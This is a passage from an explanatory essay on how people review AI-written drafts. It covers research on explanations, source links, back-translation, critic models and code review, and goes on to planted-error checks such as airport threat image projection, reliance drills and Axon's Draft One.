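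It also suggests why explanations made no difference in many earlier experiments. To check an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, for example, a person has to read the passage, and by then they could have answered the question themselves.

Explanations were easier to check in the mazes because a wrong answer always came with a visibly wrong route. A language model that wrongly writes "small left pleural effusion" may add that fluid hides the lower edge of the left lung, which makes the error more convincing. The blue line is even harder to reproduce. Software has to detect that the route crossed a wall before it can change the colour, and if it can detect that, it could look for a different route. Similarly, a system that could detect that "left" was wrong would simply write "right".

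### Explanations written by a language model

Language models' own explanations have had mixed effects. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

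| Form of the advice | AI's diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. That may be true compared with seeing the ranked list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They did better than that group partly because the AI gave them better advice and partly because they accepted correct advice more often.

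The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after they adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it showed no significant benefit when they included only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. The number of wrong diagnoses also varied by format, from four to seven of the 20 cases, and some of them may have been more convincing than others.

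Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ranked list of five options looks complete and discourages a physician from thinking of a sixth. A draft report is also a list, and reviewers may overlook a nodule it leaves out partly because the report looks complete.

### Linking each statement to its source

A source link takes the reviewer from a phrase in the draft to the evidence for it. A clerk who clicks on "30-day deadline" in the insurance letter would see the policy clause that sets a 60-day deadline. Without the link, the clerk would have to search the whole policy, and might not bother. In a radiology draft, clicking on "left pleural effusion" could outline the fluid on the image, with the patient's left and right labelled.

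The highlighted route in the maze experiments worked like a link because it placed the AI's claim directly on the maze. It helped because it could contradict the AI's answer, as the heatmaps in the study by Pesapane and colleagues may also have done. But if a model draws the outline to fit a sentence it has already written, it may outline a harmless shadow on the left, and the radiologist will see a picture that matches the claim.

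Reviewers may also see the links but never open them. Because people tend to trust a text more when it has citations, unopened links could make over-reliance worse. Designers can at least record whether reviewers open them.

Like a highlight, a link can't show a reviewer what the draft leaves out. For drafts based on text, the software could shade every part of the source that the draft doesn't use. A clerk might then notice an unused paragraph about appeals. Shading would be less useful for an X-ray, because most of the image is normal and a good report includes little about the normal parts.

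### Translating the translation back

A physician who speaks only English can't check Chinese discharge instructions by reading them. With back-translation, the software translates the Chinese back into English and displays the result beside the original, so the physician has something to read.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw back-translations (translations of the Chinese back into English), and the other 30 saw a label from a quality-estimation model, which rated how much of the meaning the translation preserved. Bilingual physicians had already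 judged which translations were inadequate and how much harm those translations could do.

| Subject of a badly translated sentence | Risk to the patient | Correctly rejected, back-translation | Correctly rejected, quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and drugs for seizures | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Draining the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
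| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Not drinking or driving while on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels nevertheless did better on the study's overall measure, which added points for right decisions and subtracted them for wrong ones, with larger gains and losses when the physician was more confident. The average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with labels and from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translations, though the second increase could be due to chance. Physicians with back-translations did better on bad translations but worse on good ones, so the aid seems to have led them to flag more translations of both kinds.

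Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what happens after the physician rejects a translation. If the physician then calls an interpreter, a false alarm wastes some time, while a missed error could lead the patient to take the wrong drug. But false alarms would be more common in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences. An earlier study they cite found potentially harmful errors in 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese and 2% of those it translated into Spanish.

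Back-translation can also hide an error. Suppose the software leaves the English word "once" in a Spanish instruction to take a pill once a day. In Spanish, "once" means eleven. The back-translation might also leave the word unchanged, and the physician would see a correct English instruction.

A question table narrows the comparison to particular facts. A language model writes questions about the original, such as "How many days should people stay at home?", and answers each one from both the original and the back-translation. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared such tables with three other aids. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether each of 20 translated sentences of COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a neighbour. Half of the translations were unsafe. People decided first without help and then with one of the aids.

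| Aid | Final decision right | Gave up a right decision | Kept a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error marks from XCOMET | 65% | 10% | 26% |
| Language model's assessment | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Back-translation | 72% | 7% | 21% |
| Question table | 77% | 8% | 15% |

Every aid except the error marks significantly improved people's decisions. The marks were unlikely to help because they were on Spanish words that the participants couldn't read. The language model's assessment led people to abandon more correct decisions than any other aid did. Question tables and back-translations seem to have had this effect less often because people could compare two English texts themselves. The difference between those two aids could be due to chance, since each group had only about 18 people.

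A professional translator can read the translation directly and has less need of either.

### Tests, small changes and the order of files

A test supplied with the code can make some errors very easy to find, because a programmer can often check the test faster than the code. But the programmer has to read the test, not just see that it passes.

However, tests leave a lot for the reviewer to do. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review short programs that came with tests of their basic functions. The researchers had planted faults in the programs but avoided obvious ones, such as bugs that would cause a crash. Developers working without AI found a median of 50% of the faults. Many were problems that tests don't usually detect, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match what the program did. In earlier research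 that the paper cites, about 77% of the issues reviewers raised were of this general kind, and 23% concerned what the program did.

Small changes are supposed to help because reviewers tire. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that they often pay less attention to the later parts of a large change. If the change is split into pieces that are reviewed at different times, the reviewer can start each one fresh. But in the experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, developers without an aid found a barely larger share of the defects in the smallest change than they did overall. Splitting can also separate two halves of an error. One change might start storing prices in cents while another still treats them as dollars, and each looks fine by itself.

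If reviewers' attention fades as they read, the order of the files should matter too. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that, in an evaluation with 29 expert reviewers, a new file order led to 23% more comments than alphabetical order. The reviewers also became somewhat better at picking out the files that needed attention. Some of the extra comments could be complaints about style, so the result doesn't show that reviewers caught 23% more problems.

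*Does Order Matter?* looks at a more important outcome, later bug fixes, in 182 open-source projects, and concludes that file order is an important and neglected factor. However, it is hard to separate the effect of a file's position from the effect of its content in project histories. In an alphabetical list, for example, a "tests" folder always comes after a "src" folder. The experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022) avoids this problem by putting one defect in the first of five files and another in the last, then swapping those files for some participants. A company could use the same method to test whether its own reviewers neglect the end of the list. If they do, the simplest remedy is to put the riskiest file first.

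### A second AI as critic

A critic model reads a task and a draft, quotes a passage from the draft and explains what is wrong with it. Unlike a highlight, this gives the reviewer a specific claim to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives the example of a program that was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked that the file's location began with those characters. The critic pointed out that a different folder whose name began the same way would also pass. A programmer might need a while to think of that problem, but can confirm it in seconds.

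To train this critic, called CriticGPT, the team paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The programmers then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques identified it. The team trained a second model to predict these ratings, then used its predictions to train CriticGPT.

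CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than programmers OpenAI employed to check ChatGPT's work. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The comparison on inserted bugs gave CriticGPT some advantage, since most of its training used bugs of the same kind. All the programs were fairly short, and the team didn't test bugs spread across many files.

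CriticGPT often invented problems or raised trivial ones, and did so much more than people did. The team could adjust the length of its critiques. With longer critiques, it found more real bugs but also made more false complaints, the same trade-off between recall and precision that applies to marks.

Some programmers started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their reviews were more complete than those of programmers working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own, and contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. The programmers improved the reviews mainly by deleting comments, which they did more often than adding new ones.

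The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first human rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second rater read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked "flawless" answers down that far only 6% of the time. The critic therefore probably found real errors that people had missed. The gap may overstate how many, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to, and a confident critique may have persuaded some raters.

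### Where programmers look when they have an AI's review

Tufano and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers begin with such a list. They compared three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. Reviewers started from nothing, from a review by ChatGPT (using GPT-4), or from a review that listed every planted fault. They had prepared this last kind of review themselves but presented it as the work of an AI.

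| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on (total) | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept on average 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, and mostly commented on the places it had flagged. They wrote longer reviews but found no more of the planted faults, and two independent developers judged ChatGPT's additional issues to be less serious than the planted ones. In one program, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

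ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, as they did when working alone, they would have found 71%. They actually found 50%, which implies that they found only about 14% of the faults ChatGPT had missed. This estimate is rough because it mixes a median with an average, and the missed faults may have been harder to find. But together with the narrower range of lines, it suggests that developers searched less for faults outside ChatGPT's list.

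Even a complete and accurate review didn't save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The review was also a limited test of their judgment, since it contained no false complaints for them to reject.

Today's models are much better programmers than GPT-4, so a current critic would probably catch more of the faults. Developers would then have fewer left to find, but they wouldn't necessarily search harder for them. Complaints from companies also suggest that irrelevant comments are a persistent nuisance. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that experts at the company found some AI reviews wrong, irrelevant or too wordy, although the researchers had asked the model for fewer than 50 words. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 proposed changes in industry,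 in which developers acted on many of the automated comments but took longer on average to close each change.

### Proofreading radiology reports

In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 as a proofreader for Chinese emergency reports. They planted 64 errors in 50 reports and mixed these with 50 correct ones. Given six example reports, the model found 84% of the errors. Two junior radiologists found 52% and 53%, and two senior radiologists found 84% and 94%.

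The team then ran the model on 800 ordinary reports that a senior doctor had not yet checked. It flagged 207, and 117 of those (57%) contained real errors. In the earlier test, about 92% of the errors it reported had been real. Such a drop is normal when errors are rarer, because there is more correct text to flag wrongly. The researchers judged that 17 of the 90 false flags could still improve the report, for example by making it clearer.

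A radiologist who checked all the flags would find more than one real error for every two reports, which seems a good use of time. But the study doesn't show whether radiologists working with the model would do this, or whether they would read the unflagged reports less carefully.

The model also checked only the text, so it could catch a report that describes a fragment beside the left little finger and then puts it beside the right one in the conclusion. It would miss an effusion that the draft consistently places on the wrong side, or a nodule that the draft never mentions. Most of the omissions it found were mismatches between the detailed findings and the conclusion. This kind of proofreading suits the slips people make when they type or dictate, but an AI draft may contain few of those and still be wrong about the image.

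### Does a critic just move the trust problem to another machine?

An AI critic's complaints are often easier to check than the draft itself. This partly answers the objection that a reviewer who couldn't be relied on to check the first AI now has to check a second. A programmer, for example, can test one specific claim about one line instead of searching the whole program. If the claim is false, the programmer loses a little time, and people who edited CriticGPT's comments were able to remove at least some false complaints.

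This depends on the reviewer being able to check the claim. The people in the study by Ki and colleagues couldn't read Spanish, so when a language model rated a translation as good or bad, they could do little but trust or ignore the rating. The objection is largely right for them. A back-translation also comes from a machine, but it at least gave them two texts to compare.

The objection is strongest for errors the critic doesn't flag. A reviewer who checks only the problems on the critic's list is trusting it to have found everything, and the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues seem to have come close to doing this. A critic may also miss the same errors as the drafting model, such as the false 30-day deadline for insurance claims. Giving the critic the insurance policy should help more than having it reread the letter, just as a proofreader of radiology drafts would need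 to see the image.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. Like other judgment-first designs, this keeps the draft from influencing the reviewer's own search, but it doesn't make the draft easier to check. Reviewers who know they will see an automated review may also search less carefully.

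## Do planted errors keep reviewers attentive, and what do they measure?

An organisation that adopts any of these designs still can't tell from its acceptance figures whether reviewers are catching errors, because nobody knows which drafts were wrong. If it plants errors in some drafts, it knows that those drafts are wrong. A hospital could, for example, change "right" to "left" in a draft and see whether the radiologist corrects it.

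Airports plant fictional weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. At one European airport, screeners who found more of the fictional weapons also found more of the real ones that testers tried to smuggle through, though screeners did better on the fictional ones. There is less evidence that planted targets keep people attentive. There seem to be no published trials of planted errors as a routine check on people who review AI drafts, although one company already sells this feature to police departments.

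### Measuring attention and maintaining it

Planted errors measure the catch rate accurately only if they resemble the AI's own errors in kind and difficulty and are few enough that reviewers work as usual. To keep reviewers attentive, though, planted errors need to be frequent, because people miss a larger share of rare errors, and reviewers should be told right away whether they caught them.

Using planted errors to keep reviewers attentive conflicts with using them to measure how well reviewers catch real errors. Suppose an insurance company puts a false deadline into every tenth letter and tells clerks each time they miss one. The clerks will soon check every deadline, which is useful if the AI tends to get deadlines wrong. But their score on planted deadlines will no longer show how well they catch a wrong name or a missing paragraph about appeals. Planting an absurd sentence instead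 might keep clerks reading to the end of the letter, but they can spot it without opening the policy.

### The reliance drill

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure mainly for measuring over-reliance. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and watches whether people accept it. People are over-reliant only if they follow AI advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so a doctor who accepts an error they would have made anyway doesn't count as over-reliant.

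One example from Hunter and colleagues is a medical practice where AI drafts replies to patients' emails. The organisers first choose errors that are easy to miss when skimming but serious enough to matter. For medical emails, any mistake that could harm a patient is serious enough. Where it is less clear which errors are serious enough, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity and seeing which ones reviewers let through.

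Staff can plant errors by editing drafts by hand or by instructing the model to mislead. When told to mislead, GPT-4o Mini attributed an unusual heart sound to a narrowed valve, but the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. It typically answered correctly without the instruction. The instruction also told the model to be as convincing as possible, so errors planted this way may be harder to catch than its accidental ones.

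Next, the organisers weigh realism against risk. An unannounced drill during ordinary work best shows what people do, but a missed error could reach a patient. In the email example, the system therefore stops doctors from sending anything during a drill, and a doctor with an urgent reply can suspend the drill. For some work, such as commanding nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a training environment.

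The model then plants a small medical error in, for example, one email in a thousand. If a doctor tries to send that email, the system flags the doctor as possibly over-reliant on the AI. Afterwards, the organisers confirm that the error did no harm and debrief the doctor. They explain that the AI makes mistakes but can also notice illnesses a doctor has overlooked, so that the doctor doesn't overcorrect and dismiss every draft.

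A doctor who fails gets a warning at first, and a training course after repeated failures. If many doctors fail, the workflow may be at fault, and the practice might add other safeguards or even stop using the AI.

Hunter and colleagues propose a trial but report no results. At least 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. Some would have no AI, some would have AI advice, and some would have AI advice with one or two planted errors and feedback after each error. If the last group followed bad advice less often but scored worse overall, the planted errors would have made them too suspicious. A one-hour trial is too short to show whether any benefit lasts.

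At one drill per thousand emails, a doctor who answers 50 emails a day would encounter a planted error about once every four working weeks. That is too rare to make errors feel common or to measure one doctor's catch rate, because 100 drills would take about nine years.

### Fictional weapons in real bags

Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the bags an airport screener inspects. When a screener suspects something and presses a button, the software immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff examine the bag further. If the screener misses a planted item, the software reports that immediately too.

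TIP records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional items they find. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain, and many airports let them resume screening only after they pass a test. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

A fictional gun shown to an airport screener exists only on the screen, so it can't get onto an aircraft. An error planted in a draft is more dangerous because a false sentence looks the same as a true one and will go out with the report unless it is removed.

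#### Does it change what people find?

TIP should help by making threats less rare and by giving screeners regular feedback. Caruso and colleagues' results suggest that feedback alone might make people more reluctant to report rare targets, but planted targets also give screeners hits and misses to learn from.

An experiment with surveillance video supports the idea that people miss a smaller share of threats when threats are more frequent. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes how 108 people watched views of a building's interior for two hours. They spent most of the time counting and sorting the hats people wore, but also had to click to call the police if they saw a threat, such as someone brandishing a knife. Those shown two threats missed about 45% of them, while those shown 25 threats missed about 25%.

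People shown 25 threats also had more practice, so some of their improvement may have come from learning what a threat looked like on these screens. FMLink gives no false-alarm figures, and people who see more threats may become more willing to call the police. The researchers had also told people exactly what to look for, whereas a hospital that plants wrong-side errors in drafts also wants its radiologists to find nodules the drafts leave out.

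The causal evidence from airports is weaker. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from one European airport and found that hit rates rose. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only a fraction of them each year. The study had no comparison group working without TIP, and such a group would be hard to find because many countries require the software.

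#### How many planted targets make a fair test?

Buser and colleagues had nearly 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners. To find out how much of a screener's score was luck, they randomly split each person's responses into two halves and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. The result, called reliability, is 0 if chance accounts for all the differences between scores and 1 if it accounts for none of them.

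Reliability rises with the number of targets. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long should have a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This standard formula fitted the airport's data well, so Buser and colleagues could use it to calculate how many fictional items each screener had to see.

| Reliability | Good enough for | Items needed, first half-year | Items needed, last half-year |
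|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Rough comparisons between groups | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | Decisions about a person, at a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about a person, ideally | 357 | 728 |

The number of items required doubled because screeners improved. When nearly everyone finds about 90% of the items, it takes many more items to tell a good screener from a very good one. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners hadn't seen enough items for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody had seen enough for 0.9.

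Reviewers of AI drafts may differ from each other more or less than screeners do, so these numbers won't carry over exactly. But an office that plants five errors a year for each reviewer has no basis for ranking them. If every reviewer had a true catch rate of 80%, about one in four would still miss at least two of the five errors and seem to have a catch rate of 60% or less.

#### Do the scores predict real detection?

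The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared 1,184 of these tests with the TIP scores of the screeners involved. Screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance of finding the item to about 85%.

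So TIP measures something real, but the score doesn't estimate how many weapons a screener would find. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener with a 90% hit rate on TIP to detect 90% of real threats, because real threats are harder to detect on average. Covert tests also use planted items. The airport's quality control team sets the rules for choosing and hiding them, and an attacker might hide things better. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite compared TIP scores with covert test results in two data sets and found a moderate correlation in one and none in the other.

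#### Images that look artificial

Part of the gap between TIP scores and real detection may come from images that don't look real. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's (2022) *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images from their airport and found 34% of them unrealistic in some way. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

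In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 other screeners search the same images for threats. In about one image in six, the item was at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to find. Items that passed through other objects were not clearly easier to find. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

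This distortion is small, and the researchers conclude that TIP should still work. But the experiment can't show whether screeners at work give some of their attention to finding artificial images instead of weapons, which would be worse than a slightly inflated score.

### Squirrels in police reports

The clearest example of planted errors in AI drafts comes from Draft One, made by the police-technology company Axon. It transcribes audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. The officer edits the report and signs a statement that it is accurate.

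Axon's *Draft One User Guide* describes a setting called "Intentionally insert obvious errors for removal". If a department switches it on, the software inserts absurd sentences into each draft, and the officer can't submit or copy the report until they have removed them. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. In another, rock-paper-scissors decides a suspect's fate.

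Few police departments seem to have wanted planted errors. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes Axon's chief executive on their reaction: "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". In 2025, the digital rights group EFF published a settings page that it had obtained from the police department in Campbell, California through a records request. EFF's description lists three options as selected, and planted errors aren't among them. The page covers only one department at one time, and there seem to be no public figures on how many departments use the setting now.

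#### What the squirrels test

An officer can delete a sentence about squirrels without remembering the incident or watching the footage. The setting therefore tests whether the officer has read the draft, not whether they have checked it. An officer who reads every sentence might still notice a real mistake, but an officer could also skim for anything ridiculous, delete it and sign.

The setting doesn't seem to produce a catch rate either. The guide lists audit entries for requesting a draft, signing the statement and changing the settings. None of these would show whether an officer removed the planted errors while reading or only after the software refused the report. Axon now lets departments keep the AI's original draft, but the software adds the errors afterwards, so that copy doesn't contain them.

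Another optional safeguard in Draft One requires officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Deleting planted errors doesn't count towards this, but moving words around does. An officer could therefore meet the requirement without checking any facts, and would have to change correct sentences if the draft was already accurate.

#### More realistic tests

The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* recommends research into planting errors that resemble real AI mistakes and monitoring whether officers correct them. A few officers who keep missing them may need training, while widespread misses would suggest a problem with the whole arrangement. According to the memo, Axon's planted errors probably don't serve this purpose because they are unlike the AI's own, but nobody has tested this.

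A Carnegie Mellon exercise described in the memo suggests that realistic errors could be much harder to catch than absurd ones. Experienced officers corrected reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of these problems, including a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text, but they would presumably have noticed an absurd error, such as an out-of-place mention of a squirrel.

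Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also recommends a realistic test in its guidance on AI. In "mystery shopping", an organisation gives human reviewers misleading data that they should disagree with, to find out whether they just approve whatever the system produces.

### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors can also help an organisation estimate how many real errors its reviewers have missed. Software engineers call this error seeding. It works like estimating the number of fish in a lake by releasing some tagged ones and counting how many turn up in the next catch.

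Suppose a hospital plants 50 errors in AI drafts and its radiologists correct 40 of them. That is a catch rate of 80%, though with only 50 errors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 66% to 90%. The radiologists also corrected 24 real errors in the same drafts. If they caught 80% of the real errors too, there were 24/0.8 = 30 to begin with, and about 6 remain.

| Catch rate for real errors | Real errors at the start | Still in the drafts |
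|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 |
| 80% | 30 | 6 |
| 66% | 36 | 12 |
| 50% | 48 | 24 |

The first three rows show how far luck could move the estimate. The last row shows what happens if real errors are harder to find than planted ones. The hospital would believe that 6 errors had escaped when the true number was 24, and planting more errors of the same kind would make it more certain of that estimate without correcting it.

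To find out which row it is in, the hospital has to look for real errors directly. It could ask an independent radiologist to review 100 of the 500 finished reports without time pressure. If the radiologist found 4 errors, all 500 reports would contain about 20, which is much closer to 24 than to 6. This estimate would be rough because it is based on only 4 errors, and the independent radiologist might miss some too. Police in Boulder, Colorado, tried a similar check in a monthly audit that compared AI-assisted reports with video footage.

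Omissions should also make up about the same share of the planted errors as they do of the AI's real errors. A hospital can plant an omission by deleting a true sentence about a nodule. If it only inserts false statements, its estimate won't cover missing findings, which reviewers seem to catch less often.

#### False alarms

Planted errors don't measure how often reviewers spoil good text. A test made only of planted errors would give Reviewers A and B from the worked example the same score, although B spoiled far more sound drafts. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) makes the same point about hit rates, which rise if a screener simply becomes more willing to call something a threat.

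Some airport systems avoid this problem by showing complete stored images of bags, some with a weapon and some without, so that they can count false alarms as well as hits. An organisation that reviews AI drafts could do the same by mixing in drafts that experts have already confirmed are sound.

### How many errors would keep people alert?

Suppose an office reviews 500 drafts, 5 of which contain a real error. Planting one error in each of 10 other drafts triples the number of errors reviewers have to find, but it raises the share of drafts with an error only from 1% to 3%.

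It is hard to say how much that would help, because both experiments tested increases much larger than a tripling. Wolfe and colleagues found their large difference by comparing targets in 1% of searches with targets in half of them. The office would have to plant 245 errors to make half its drafts faulty. The surveillance experiment compared 2 threats with 25.

Planted errors may work better through incentives. A reviewer may never see the damage a real error does, but can learn of a missed planted error within minutes. Lijo's formula gives a rough idea of how much this could help. The example here keeps the earlier assumptions that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600. It compares two reviewers who both believe that 1% of drafts contain a real error, and assumes that they take planted errors as seriously as real ones.

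| | Real error rate 1%, as the reviewer believes | Real error rate 10%, ten times what the reviewer believes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time per draft, without planted errors | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Checking time per draft, with 10 planted | 6.3 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| Extra checking over 500 drafts | 46 hours | 46 hours |
| Extra real errors caught | 3 of 5 | 28 of 50 |
| Later work saved | 28 hours | 278 hours |

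The planted errors take more time than they save when the reviewer already knew the true error rate, but they save about six times as much time as they take when the reviewer trusted the AI too much. Neither column includes the time spent making and removing the planted errors. Planting therefore helps with reviewers who check too little, and an office would do well to find out whether its reviewers do, perhaps with an audit, before planting errors all year round.

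### When a planted error escapes

The most obvious objection to planting errors is that the organisation may end up publishing them. A planted "left" in place of "right" could send a surgeon to the wrong side of the chest. A police officer who missed a planted error would certify a false report. The Federation of American Scientists' memo quotes prosecutors in King County, Washington, describing an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Defence lawyers can bring up such a mistake for years, whenever the officer testifies.

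Axon, like Hunter and colleagues, relies on a lock that stops the draft from going out until the planted error is gone. But according to a 2025 EFF investigation, Axon told one police department about a bug that had let officers bypass its safeguards against unread reports at least three times. EFF doesn't mention any planted errors getting out this way, but a lock with that fault could let them through.

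A safer design would keep the clean draft as the official copy and show the planted error only on the reviewer's screen, as TIP does, so that a missed error would not go out in the report. However, reviewers might make edits based on the error. A radiologist who believed the planted "left" might add a recommendation to drain the left side, and the report would then contradict itself once the original word was restored. The software would have to reveal the error as soon as the radiologist tried to sign and prompt a second look at the clean version, just as screeners inspect the bag again.

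Removing a planted error from the text doesn't remove it from the reviewer's memory, and the radiologist may already have telephoned a colleague about the left lung. The problem is more serious for police officers because their memory is evidence. Stanley argues that officers should give their account before they see any video, since later information can change what a person remembers. A realistic planted sentence about a knife could also change the memory of an officer who is the only witness. The squirrels are a poor test of checking, but officers won't mistake them for something they saw.

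Organisations can avoid most of this by planting errors in closed cases. A hospital could put an old X-ray with a faulty draft into the radiologist's queue, and nothing the radiologist signed would affect a patient. Evans and colleagues did much the same when they slipped 100 test mammograms into ordinary screening work. Planting errors in closed cases takes more reading time than planting them in current drafts, because the radiologist would not otherwise have to review the closed cases.

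### Reviewers who look for the planted error

People who know that a draft may contain a planted error can start looking for that error instead of for mistakes in general. This is most likely when the planted errors are absurd, but realistic ones can also have a recognisable style, especially if one person writes them all or one model produces them from the same instruction. In the experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the marking software may have detected planted errors more easily than the model's own errors, and reviewers who read a model's drafts every day might do the same.

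The best source of planted errors is probably the AI's own past mistakes. When a radiologist corrects a mistake in an AI draft, the hospital can save it and reuse it in a similar case. The hospital can also test its planted errors by mixing them with real ones and asking reviewers to tell them apart. If reviewers do no better than chance, they will gain little by looking specifically for planted errors. Reused errors are still a biased sample, because they include only errors that somebody caught.

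Feedback can also mislead reviewers. A screener who reports a suspicious object and learns that it wasn't a fictional item may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe, a risk that Buser and colleagues mention as one reason to keep running covert tests. Similarly, a clerk who questions a deadline and learns that nobody planted it might conclude that the deadline is right. The message should therefore lead straight to a check of the deadline, just as the message at an airport leads to a further examination of the bag.

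### Trust, consent and the Linux kernel

Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could make a workplace unpleasant, with employees anxious that someone may trick them at any moment. Employees might also start rejecting good drafts, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Planted errors also make the AI look worse than it is. In the office with 5 real errors and 10 planted ones, a reviewer who isn't told which are which will see three times as many mistakes as the AI made. Debriefing can correct that impression if it includes the AI's true error rate.

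Covert testing can go badly wrong, as a well-known case from software shows. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send flawed patches (proposed code changes) to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to show that an attacker could hide a security flaw in what looked like a small repair. They planned to email a warning as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before it could enter the kernel.

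None of the flawed patches entered the kernel, according to a later review by the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board. The maintainers were still furious when the experiment became widely known in April 2021. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, banned contributions from the whole university, and volunteers rechecked hundreds of its earlier patches in case they were also malicious. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. The university's ethics board had decided that the project wasn't research on human subjects, although its purpose was to test whether people would notice the flaws.

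The case is a stronger argument against testing people who haven't agreed to it than against planting errors. The maintainers didn't work for the researchers, nobody in charge of the kernel had authorised the test, and volunteers lost time to it. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them but didn't know which bag would contain the next fictional weapon. A hospital can likewise tell its radiologists that some drafts will contain planted errors and who will see the results.

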